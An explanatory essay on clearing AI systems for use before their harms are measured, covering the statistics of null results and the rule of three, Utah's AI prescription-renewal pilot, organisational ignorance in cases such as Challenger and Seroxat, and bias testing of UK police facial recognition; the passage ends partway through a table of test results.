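# Clearing AI systems for use when their harms have not been measured

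## When finding no harm is evidence of safety

Clearing an AI system means deciding that people may use it. A developer clears a model by releasing it, a hospital or police force by buying it, and a regulator or court by allowing its use. They often have to decide while some possible harm is still *unmeasured*, meaning nobody has run a test that could show whether it occurs and how often. In other cases, somebody has run a test and found no harm or no statistically significant difference, which is called a *null result*. Of these two situations, only a null result can be evidence of safety, and whether it is depends on the test. People often treat the two alike.

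### A prescription pilot in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions. A patient answers questions online, and the system reviews the patient's prescription history, then either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. It can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Strictly, state and federal law do not allow software to do this. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

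By then, Doctronic had told Utah's regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But the company had reviewed those cases itself, and urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions. People come to urgent care with a new complaint, whereas a renewal goes wrong when the complaint is old and something else has changed since the last prescription. One clinician told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that patients seen after six months often have a different history or situation. The 99.2% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often the system renews a drug that a patient should have stopped taking.

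Utah put its main check inside the pilot. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each medication category before the system may handle that category alone, and 10% of the interactions after that. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes a much laxer check, in which doctors review the first 250 patients in total as they come in and the next 1,000 after the fact. If doctors review 250 renewals and find nothing wrong, how much safer should we believe the system to be?

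### What a clean result is worth

That depends mostly on the *detection probability*, the chance that the test would have shown the harm if the harm were there. (Statisticians call it *power*.) It also depends on how likely the harm seemed beforehand and, a little, on how often the test raises a false alarm over a harmless system. Bayes' rule puts these together. Write p for the prior chance of harm, d for the detection probability and f for the false-alarm rate. After a clean result,

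chance of harm = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of systems that are harmful and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass, whether harmful or not.

If 100 of 1,000 AI systems cause a given harm, p is 10%. If f is 5%, 855 of the 900 harmless systems pass. A test that catches 30% of the harmful systems passes the other 70, so 70 of the 925 systems that pass are harmful, and a clean result lowers the chance of harm only from 10% to 7.6%. If the test catches 95% of the harmful systems, only 5 of the 860 that pass are harmful, or about 0.6%. With no test, there is no result to put into the formula, and the chance stays at 10%.

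If the detection probability is instead 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, harmful and harmless systems pass equally often. A clean result is then no evidence of safety, and the probability that the system is harmful stays at 10%.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial had 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. It had a 5% chance of finding the difference they wanted to be able to detect, which is the same as the chance that a test at the usual significance threshold finds a difference when none exists. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of differences compatible with the data, included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure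 rate.

That trial was not unusual. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials from 1978–79 that had found no significant difference. Only 30% of them were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness. Altman and Bland also discuss trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials had found a statistically significant effect on their own, but the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths, and doctors took a long time to recognize the treatment's value. If told "there is no evidence that A causes B", Altman and Bland would first ask whether there is any information at all. If there is, they want to know the size of the association and its uncertainty, not just that it was "not significant".

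The error has persisted despite this advice. In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), the same two statisticians still found it in the medical journal *BMJ*, where one paper had declared the removal of adenoids ineffective against ear infections even though its confidence interval allowed for an 18% absolute reduction in risk. For *Crossing the null does not mean "no effect"*, Agarwal and colleagues surveyed internal medicine physicians and found that fewer than 20% identified a non-zero effect when the interval included zero. Police buyers and city councils are unlikely to do better than physicians, who read trial results as part of their job.

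The slogan in Altman and Bland's 1995 title, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", is false if taken literally, as Stephens (2011) shows in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. If finding bear tracks outside a cabin would make it more likely that a bear had visited, then looking and finding none must make it less likely. This holds only if someone looks, because a person who never checks the snow sees no tracks whether or not a bear came. Stephens applies this to drugs, arguing that if nobody has looked for side effects, their absence from the record is not even slight evidence that the drug has none.

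In practice d is often a guess, and people guess differently. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, discusses an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who holds that a failed search for a fossil linking two species counts against a common ancestor, but usually very little. Strevens replies that how little depends on how likely such an animal was to leave a fossil and how likely the expedition was to dig where it lay, and scientists have no agreed figures for either. They can agree that an empty dig counts against the animal's existence and still not know whether it never lived or they stopped digging too soon.

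AI testers are in the same position. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed unable to play the video game Minecraft until researchers gave it suitable supporting software. The earlier failure was due to the test set-up. CeSIA concludes that evaluations can confirm a capability but cannot conclusively prove one absent. That is true, but a clean result that lowers the chance of harm from 10% to 0.6% is very useful even though it isn't proof. The calculation should still account for doubt about d. Someone who gives equal weight to 30% and 95% should use the average, 62.5%, and a clean result then leaves a 4.2% chance of harm. It is better still to measure d, by running the test on systems known to cause the harm and counting how many it flags.

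People don't need expertise in machine learning to ask which harms a test would have caught. Mayo (1985) argued that the public's role in disputes over hazards need not be limited to questions of values, and that statistical questions of this kind could help people understand and resolve those disputes.

### The rule of three

Many harms are better described as rates, although we have assumed so far that a system either causes a harm or does not. For example, a chatbot may give dangerous advice in some small fraction r of its conversations. A tester who has seen no dangerous advice wants to know how large r could still be.

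One conversation is clean with probability 1 − r, and n independent conversations are all clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. As r grows, an unbroken clean run becomes harder to believe. The usual cut-off is the value of r at which the run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If no events occur in n trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on the event rate is about 3/n. The bound r solves (1 − r)^n = 0.05, and for small r, ln(1 − r) is very nearly −r, which gives r ≈ 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this *rule of three* to doctors in a 1983 paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues later directed it at surgeons who claimed zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations, and recommended it for n above 30, in "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995).

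Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell Hanley and Lippman-Hand's main example. An old contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. If the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients reacted. Bringing the bound down to the old rate would take 2,000 patients without a reaction.

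If 1,000 test conversations with a chatbot show no harm, the upper bound on its rate of harmful conversations is 0.3%. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* gives the same figure for an adverse event that nobody saw in a study of 1,000 people. That bound might be low enough for a tool with a few thousand users. But if 300 million people each have one conversation, a rate of 0.3% would mean 900,000 harmful conversations, and the test does not rule that out. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million test conversations with no harm.

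Even these figures are optimistic, because the rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and the tester notices every harm. If the 1,000 conversations are 50 prompts with 20 rewordings each, and every rewording of a prompt gives the same result, then n is 50 and the bound is 6%. If the grader catches only 30% of harmful conversations, the bound is 3/(0.3 × 1,000), or 1%.

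An upper bound on risk is not a best estimate, and Winkler and colleagues object to using it as one. Starting from the belief that a new contrast agent is probably about as risky as the old one, they find that the expected risk after 167 patients without harm is 0.022%, far below the upper bound of 1.8%. They also show that a cautious bound on one number can lead people to underestimate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while their best estimate was 5.3%. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) reports that the two ends of the confidence interval give chances of 1.7% and 100%, a range too wide to be useful. The argument for using a best estimate instead of a cautious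 bound is good when an older agent has a long record. A new kind of AI system often has no such predecessor, and then the prior is mostly opinion.

In Utah, 250 clean renewals would put the upper bound on the rate of bad renewals at 1.2%, or 240 in every 20,000. An error that occurs once in 500 renewals would have about a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 250. After that, doctors would review one interaction in ten, so any single bad renewal would have at best a 10% chance of being caught. The review is much more likely to catch a repeated mistake, since one that the system makes 30 times has a 96% chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

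Over the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended and wanted more information, such as lab results, on the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician had found 97% of the renewals appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. Agreement also doesn't show that the renewals were harmless, because the physicians judged from what the AI had gathered and could easily miss anything it had failed to ask a patient about.

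### Four ways to hear of no harm

An outsider who hears of no harm from an AI system may be in any of four situations. The table gives the chance of harm in each, using the same numbers as before.

| Situation | Chance of harm, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| Nobody tested | 10% |
| A weak test (30% detection) found nothing | 7.6% |
| A strong test (95% detection) found nothing | 0.6% |
| A strong test found harm, and nobody passed it on or acted on it | 68%, for those who saw the result |

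The strong test flags 95 harmful systems and 45 harmless ones, so a flagged system has a 68% chance of being harmful (95 out of 140). People outside the organisation don't see these alarms unless it reports them. In one version of the problem, Stephens imagines a friend at the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks, so anyone who knows about the friend can learn nothing from clean snow. Most organisations hide less than the friend does. Suppose that a developer runs the strong test and reports only one alarm in five. A regulator who hears of no alarm should then put the chance of harm at 8.3%, which is higher than after a weak test with honest reporting. A regulator who assumes that every alarm is reported will put it at 0.6%.

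### Inferring safety and accepting uncertainty

Evidence can make the claim that a system is safe more or less likely, but using the system without knowing is a decision, and it can be a good one even when the chance of harm is still 10%. Suppose that using a system brings a benefit B, and that the system does damage L if it turns out to be harmful. On average, the benefit outweighs the damage as long as L is less than B divided by the chance of harm. At 10%, the damage can be up to ten times the benefit. That limit rises to 13 times if the weak test finds no harm, and to about 170 times if the strong test finds none. If the damage would be only twice the benefit, there is a case for using the system untested. If it would be 100 times the benefit, use is justified only after the system passes the strong test.

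Reversibility matters because it reduces L. An organisation that can switch a system off suffers only a fraction of the damage, provided that somebody is looking for harm and has a decent chance of spotting it early. Switching the system off does not help people it has already hurt.

Utah has a respectable argument for taking a limited risk with AI prescription renewals, and it does not depend on the system being safe. The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, expected fewer missed doses and fewer needless emergency visits. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, points to the shortage of providers in rural areas and thinks the safeguards are meaningful. A patient who runs out of blood pressure pills because no doctor is free also comes to harm. When the state's Medical Licensing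 Board asked in April for the pilot to stop, Utah's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation and that the system could not start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances. The state has also removed several drugs from the list of those the system can renew because of safety concerns, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, including one for irregular heartbeats, where a mistake can be hard to undo.

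Chemical regulators have given opposite answers to the separate question of who should have to produce the evidence in the meantime. Altman and Bland thought it usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. But they doubted that missing evidence could justify doing nothing when the public is already exposed to a possible hazard.

An organisation has a reason to keep measuring a risk it has knowingly accepted, but if it believes it has shown safety, it has a reason to stop measuring and expand use. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hope to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, if the system proves safe. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the experiment had grown to include pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had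 signed on. According to TechTarget, Mello worries about "scope creep", in which a vendor can change a tool significantly after a buyer has accepted it, without the scrutiny the tool first received. If Doctronic's system changed in this way, the 250 reviewed renewals would be evidence about a version that patients no longer use.

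## How organisations come not to know about harms

A strong test is useful only if somebody runs it and acts on the result. Sociologists of risk, who study how institutions decide what counts as dangerous, have examined why this often doesn't happen. Researchers in a newer field, ignorance studies, examine how things stay unknown when people could find them out. The main ideas in both fields come from particular cases, and in most of those nobody simply lied about a harm.

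### Getting used to a warning

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, which stiffen in the cold, were supposed to seal each joint. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had found signs of gas getting past an inner ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger, lingering guilt and lessons learned*.

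NASA's engineers had expected no damage to the shuttle's O-rings. When they found some, they worked out that the second ring would hold if the first failed, so they classed the damage as acceptable and NASA kept flying. That decision became the precedent for judging flights over the next few years, and a little more damage then seemed acceptable too. By mid-1985 the rings were eroding on every flight. The engineers found this reassuring, because they had changed a procedure and expected the change to cause erosion. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997) calls this process the *normalisation of deviance*.

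According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA had officially listed the O-rings since December 1982 as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a flight in 1985 damaged a second ring, Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, placed a constraint on launches, then waived it six times in a row.

One safe flight is weak evidence that a shuttle is safe. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of ending in disaster, there would still be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. None of the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last had launched with O-rings anywhere near as cold as the forecast for that launch implied.

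That forecast was for 26°F at launch time. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone not to launch with O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been at any launch so far. NASA's managers objected strongly, and one said he was appalled. Thiokol's executives left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and recommended launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been put in the position of proving the launch unsafe, when a normal review required proof that the shuttle was ready. Robert Lund, the vice-president who changed his recommendation, described the same reversal and said he noticed it only several days later.

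The *burden of proof* is the rule that determines who must produce evidence and what happens if nobody does. In a normal review, the shuttle stayed on the ground if nobody could produce good evidence, but that night it would fly. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that all the seals would fail in the cold, because five of them held even on launch day.

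But the engineers could have shown that cold raised the risk, and they failed to do so partly because they were rushed. According to Vaughan, they set themselves a deadline so that NASA could cancel before it began fuelling, divided up the charts and never looked over the full set. The charts included a launch at 75°F with O-ring damage, which made temperature look irrelevant, and left out the flights with no damage. When those flights are included, all four of the coldest launches had damaged O-rings, against three of about 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be less than a 1 in 200 chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage.

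### Who pays while nobody tests

At NASA, the burden of proof shifted in one evening without anyone deciding that it should. For industrial chemicals, legislators in the United States and the European Union deliberately chose who would bear it, and they made different choices.

About 62,000 chemicals were on the American market when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing them in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Their makers had to test them only if the EPA issued a rule requiring it. To issue a rule, the agency had to show that the existing data were insufficient, and either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that companies made it in large amounts and people or the environment were substantially exposed. For a chemical made in small amounts, the EPA therefore needed some evidence of risk before it could require testing. Each rule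 took between two and ten years and cost the agency up to $234,000, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors.

Stephenson (2006) told the Senate in *Chemical Regulation* that by 2006 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on its list. At that pace, testing them all would take more than 8,000 years. The agency had banned or limited only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals since 1976.

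New chemicals got more attention, and EPA reviews led to some action on more than 3,600 of them. But companies had to submit only the data they already had, and the EPA estimated that just 15% of notices for new chemicals included any health and safety data. Companies also had to report information that reasonably supported a conclusion of substantial risk. This gave them a reason not to test their chemicals, because a company that had never run a test had nothing to report.

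The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, makes manufacturers, importers and users responsible for ensuring that their chemicals do no harm. A company must generally register any substance, old or new, that it makes or imports at one tonne or more a year. Under Article 5, *No data, no market*, it may not make or sell the substance in the EU until it has done so. The amount of information required rises at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

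Suppose that testing a chemical costs $2 million and that its maker earns $1 million a year from it. Under the 1976 law, the maker goes on earning while nobody tests, and if the chemical is harmful, people exposed to it become ill. Under a strict "no data, no market" rule, every year without data costs the maker $1 million, so it has a good reason to test quickly. If the chemical earns only $100,000 a year, the maker will probably drop it instead, and customers will lose the product even if it is harmless. This happened on a small scale in America too, where GAO found that companies sometimes withdrew a new chemical rather than pay for tests the EPA had asked for.

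The European default also harms people, though they are harder to identify because nobody keeps a list of useful chemicals that never reached the market. A registered substance is not necessarily safe, either. Companies can meet some of the requirements with existing data or computer models, and REACH exempts polymers, which include most plastics, from registration.

Congress rewrote the US chemical safety law in 2016, making it easier for the EPA to order tests and requiring it to reach a finding on each new chemical. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency then missed most of its deadlines for reviewing chemicals, partly because of poor workforce planning. A regulator needs enough staff to use its powers, regardless of who has to produce the data.

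### When knowing would be awkward

The chemical companies' incentive was mostly financial. The sociologist Linsey McGoey has argued that regulators can also have reasons not to know about harms. Her main example is the antidepressant paroxetine, sold in Britain as Seroxat.

In the 1990s the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine (Seroxat), now part of GlaxoSmithKline, ran trials in depressed children and adolescents. The drug had no licence for that use, but British doctors could prescribe it to under-18s, and many did. In 2003 GlaxoSmithKline gave the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, data showing that paroxetine did not work for depression in this group and raised the risk of suicidal behaviour. The MHRA warned doctors within weeks. It then investigated the company for four and a half years and announced in 2008 that there would be no prosecution, because the law had not clearly required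 companies to report trials of unlicensed uses. Linsey McGoey and the lawyer Emily Jackson examined that decision in a 2009 article on Seroxat and argued that regulators had taken for granted a duty of candour that had large gaps.

McGoey calls the wider pattern *strategic ignorance*, which means not finding something out, or keeping it unknown, because not knowing is useful. She applies the idea to the MHRA itself in "On the Will to Ignorance in Bureaucracy" (2007). If a regulator finds that a drug it licensed does harm, it has also found evidence against its own decision. While the evidence stays ambiguous, officials can say that they had no grounds to act. In 2004 Richard Brook, head of the mental health charity Mind, resigned from the MHRA's expert group on these drugs. He said the agency had held data for more than a decade showing that higher doses of Seroxat generally worked no better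 than the standard one, and that it had failed to tell doctors.

### Questions without a sponsor

In the paroxetine case, researchers had at least run the trials. Some sociologists call research that nobody carries out *undone science*. In "Undone Science" (2010), Scott Frickel, David Hess and colleagues use the term for studies that social movements and community groups have identified as useful, but that nobody has funded or finished. These groups can usually say exactly what they want to know, but they lack the money for the research or the standing to get others to do it.

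One case concerns air pollution beside refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana. Residents wanted to know what they were breathing when the smell was at its worst, so they took air samples over a few minutes with cheap kits made from plastic buckets. Officials gave the results little weight because air quality standards applied to averages over a day or a year. If pollution rises to 50 times its normal level for 15 minutes, the average for that day goes up by only about half. A monitor built to check the daily average will probably miss such peaks, so its clean record is weak evidence that there were none. Regulators had no standard for short peaks, so they did not collect the data that might have led to one, and the plants' owners had no reason to pay for collecting it.

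An organisation can remain unaware of a harm without anyone having decided against researching it. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck made a similar point about blame, which he called *organised irresponsibility*. In a Bavarian town he describes, dust containing lead and arsenic fell from a glassworks' chimneys, and residents had rashes and headaches. The prosecution nearly came to nothing because other glassworks in the area emitted the same pollutants, and the law required proof that a particular factory had caused a particular injury. Additional polluters expose residents to more lead but make each polluter harder to convict, so no factory has much reason to measure its own share of the pollution.

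### Harms that appear only in use

Beck also thought that some technologies reverse the normal order of science, in which testing comes before use. Engineers cannot fully check a theory of reactor safety until they have built reactors and run them for years, which makes the people living nearby part of the experiment. He overstates this, since engineers can test pumps, valves and control rooms separately and can start with one small reactor. But they can learn how the parts, the operators and the surroundings behave together over decades only by running reactors for that long.

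Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, classifies such problems by whether people can list the possible outcomes and assign probabilities to them. If they can do both, he calls it *risk*. If they can list the outcomes but have no good basis for the probabilities, he calls it *uncertainty*, and the O-rings at 26°F are a fair example. If they cannot complete the list, he calls it *ignorance*. Manufacturers adopted CFCs as safe refrigerants in the 1930s, and nobody listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible outcome until the 1970s. (Stirling has a fourth category, *ambiguity*, for disputes over which outcomes matter.) The formula for updating on a clean result applies to risk, because it needs a prior and a detection probability for a named harm, and nobody can supply either for a harm that nobody has thought of.

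People often believe they face a risk when they are in fact ignorant. Brian Wynne, another sociologist, studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after rain brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The government restricted the sale of their sheep and expected the restrictions to last three weeks, because its scientists assumed that the soil would lock the caesium away, as clay does. But the grass could still take up caesium from the acidic, peaty soil of the fells, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. The farmers knew a good deal about the land and how sheep grazed it, but officials made little use of that knowledge.

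White and Lidskog (2021), in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, regard ignorance as a regular part of regulating AI and say regulators should plan for it instead of being embarrassed by it. They see three limits on what anyone can know: developers cannot find out everything about how a system will behave before they deploy it, new research uncovers new questions, and some surprises are impossible to anticipate. They retell an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose student trained a system to pick out photographs of animals. The system had learned to look for blurry backgrounds, which photographers often use behind an animal. Testing it on more photographs of the same kind would have given good results without revealing the mistake.

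White and Lidskog want more research into how systems fail in real settings, and safeguards in those settings to contain the damage when they do. This is sensible, but the first limit they describe combines two different obstacles. They say developers cannot know everything in advance, partly because of time and cost and partly because trained neural networks are so hard to understand. Money can remove the first obstacle but not always the second, so a developer who skipped a $10,000 test should not be able to excuse it by saying that AI is inherently unpredictable.

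### Was it deliberate?

All these explanations can be criticised for finding motives where there was only expense, difficulty or hurry. Ignorance is normal, and everyone who skips a test saves money and avoids possible bad news, so an organisation's gain from not knowing doesn't show that it stayed ignorant for that reason. The remedy depends on the reason. A subsidy may be enough if tests cost too much, and more time may be enough if people were rushed, but if an organisation does not want the answer, somebody else has to run the test.

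Vaughan was looking for a case of organisational misconduct and at first thought the Challenger disaster was one, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. She later concluded that it was a mistake. In the archives she found that the engineers who opposed the launch had themselves recommended flying in earlier years, and that NASA's managers had followed the agency's launch rules. She also notes that if the managers had thought the morning unsafe, they could have waited until the afternoon, when the forecast was for 40 to 50°F.

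Vaughan's evidence from the engineers' record is strong. Her argument about the afternoon is weaker, because 50°F was still below Thiokol's proposed limit, and she herself says managers dreaded having that limit apply to every later launch. Thiokol also faced a $10 million penalty for a delay caused by its boosters, and an $800 million contract was up for renewal. Vaughan accepts that there was pressure to keep to the schedule, but thinks it worked mainly through habits that everyone shared, including the engineers.

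Some people avoid finding out about harm they might do, even when the information is free. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) showed this in a laboratory experiment in which subjects chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. When subjects could see that the option paying them slightly more would leave the stranger much worse off, 74% gave it up. Other subjects had to click a button to see what the stranger would get. Clicking was free, so expense cannot explain why 44% did not click. Far more people in this second group took the selfish option. The experiment does not measure how often companies or agencies avoid such information.

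Outside a laboratory, the nearest equivalent is an organisation that turns down data or a test that someone else offers to pay for. The pattern of missing results can also help show whether an organisation is avoiding bad news. Haste and tight budgets should leave gaps in good and bad news alike, whereas avoidance will leave gaps mainly where bad news is likely. Changes in the law can help too. If a company operating under American rules called a test impossible, then ran it to keep its European market, difficulty doesn't explain why it hadn't run the test earlier, although cost still might. Internal documents are the most direct evidence, but they usually come out only through leaks and lawsuits.

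By these standards, there is little sign that the EPA wanted to stay ignorant about old chemicals. Its rules were slow and expensive, and its officials told auditors that they could review far more chemicals if they had the power to require tests once production passed a certain level.

The evidence against paroxetine's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, is much stronger. The company published one trial in adolescents that presented the drug as effective, and left another with poor results unpublished. In a leaked internal document from 1998, staff advised managing the release of the results to limit commercial damage. The company said in its defence that no single trial had shown a clear rise in suicidal behaviour, and that the rise appeared only when it pooled the trials. That is plausible, since small trials can easily miss a real effect, as they did with clot-dissolving drugs. But it doesn't explain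 why nobody pooled the trials sooner, and the 1998 document was about the drug's failure to work, which the company already knew about.

The case against the MHRA is weaker than the one against the company. McGoey shows that ambiguity was convenient for the regulator, and Brook's complaint suggests that the agency neglected data it already had. Neither is evidence that officials chose not to look, because an overworked agency could have left the same files unread.

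## Police facial recognition in the United Kingdom

In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that a police force must find out whether its facial recognition software is biased, even if nobody has pointed to any sign of bias. The judges did not decide what should happen if nobody checked. Police searched a national database of faces for another three years before the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned an independent test of the software, which found that it was badly biased at some settings.

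### The Bridges case

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with photographs on a watchlist. The software converts each face to a set of numbers, scores how similar each passer-by is to each person on the watchlist, and alerts an officer if a score passes a threshold. Police can usually choose the threshold. Lowering it identifies more of the people they want but also produces more false alerts.

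South Wales Police used a facial recognition system supplied by NEC at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The system may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all of them belonging to people of no interest to the police.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said the cameras had captured his image twice, and he took the force to court with the support of the campaign group Liberty. He argued partly that the police had breached the *public sector equality duty*, which requires public bodies to consider how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. The lower court rejected his claim in 2019 and noted that it had seen no evidence of racial or gender bias in this software.

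The Court of Appeal accepted that there was no evidence of bias in the software, but said that relying on this was to "put the cart before the horse". The duty exists so that public bodies do not overlook things they ought to know. The police could not meet it by pointing to a lack of evidence when they had never looked for any. They only had to take reasonable steps to find out. The judges did not find that the software was biased.

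Dominic Edgell, a constable in the force, reviewed about a year of deployments, in which the software had raised 290 alerts. Of these, 82 were correct and 208 were false. About 98% of the people in each group were white, and Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias by gender or ethnicity.

A false-alert rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who could have set one off. Nobody knew how many such people there were in any group, because the system deleted the face of everyone it did not match. Of the 208 false alerts, 124 were for men and 84 for women. If 100,000 people walked past the cameras and half were women, the software wrongly flagged 0.25% of the men and 0.17% of the women. If only a quarter were women, as might happen outside a sports ground, it wrongly flagged 0.17% of the men and 0.34% of the women. The same alerts could therefore come from software that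 wrongly flags women a third less often than men or twice as often.

The figures on ethnicity were even less useful. Only about three of the false alerts were for people who were not white, so the false alert rate for that group would have been very uncertain even with a full count of the crowd.

In Edgell's numbers, about 82% of the alerts for women were false, against 66% of those for men. A gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand if the alerts were independent, but they were not, because a number of the women's false alerts came from just two people on the watchlist, whose generic features matched many passers-by. The share of false alerts also depends on how many wanted men and women happened to walk past. The gap was a good reason to test the software, but it could not show bias by itself.

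The force's barrister argued that the police could not have known who was in the crowd, because they deleted the faces to protect people's privacy. The judges agreed, but said the software might still be biased and needed to be tested for this. A tester can check for bias without knowing who was in a crowd by recruiting volunteers, recording their sex and ethnicity, and counting how often the software gets each of them wrong.

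NEC would not reveal which faces it had trained the software on, because it considered the information commercially sensitive. One of its managers told the court that the training set had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University whose evidence Bridges relied on, replied that this did not rule out bias. The judges thought NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but held that the police could not delegate their duty to a supplier. The secrecy was less of an obstacle to checking for bias than the evidence in court suggested, because a test on volunteers needs only the finished software.

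The lower court had been impressed by a "human failsafe", which required two people, at least one of them a police officer, to agree before anyone acted on an alert. The Court of Appeal answered that people misidentify faces too, as judges regularly warn juries, and that the police could not learn from the failsafe whether their software was biased. The judges said that, if anything, it was more important to collect that information because the force was only running a trial.

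The court declared that the force had broken the law and hoped that other forces would check their own software. A year later, in August 2021, the Metropolitan Police in London won Home Office funding for a test (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The laboratory, the national measurement institute, carried out the test. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the laboratory found settings at which live recognition with NEC's software showed no statistically significant differences between groups. NEC releases a new version roughly once a year, so the result is weak evidence about the version that South Wales Police was using in 2017.

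### The Police National Database

The national database uses different software and has a different purpose. Police take an image of an unknown suspect, for instance from a security camera or doorbell, and search for similar faces among about 19 million custody photographs. This is called *retrospective* facial recognition. The database has offered it since 2013, and forces now run about 25,000 searches a month using software from the company Cognitec, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

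The Home Office upgraded the software in 2021. The journalists Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the department's own tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men, and performance that varied across racial groups. The department commissioned independent testing in the winter of 2023, ten years after the first searches and more than three years after the Bridges ruling.

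Testers for the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) searched for the faces of 401 volunteers, from acting agencies and the police cadets, among about 180,000 custody photographs. The custody photographs included equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. This balance matters because the software mostly confuses people of the same sex and ethnicity, so a group with few photographs in the database will have few false matches. In South Wales, a mostly white watchlist could on its own have kept down the number of false alerts for Black passers-by.

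In 3,513 searches the volunteer had a reference photograph in the database, and the software ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer had no photograph there, so any match above the threshold was false. The table shows how often the first kind of search found the right person and how often the second kind returned somebody else.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match: white | False match: Asian | False match: Black | False match: Black women |
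|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

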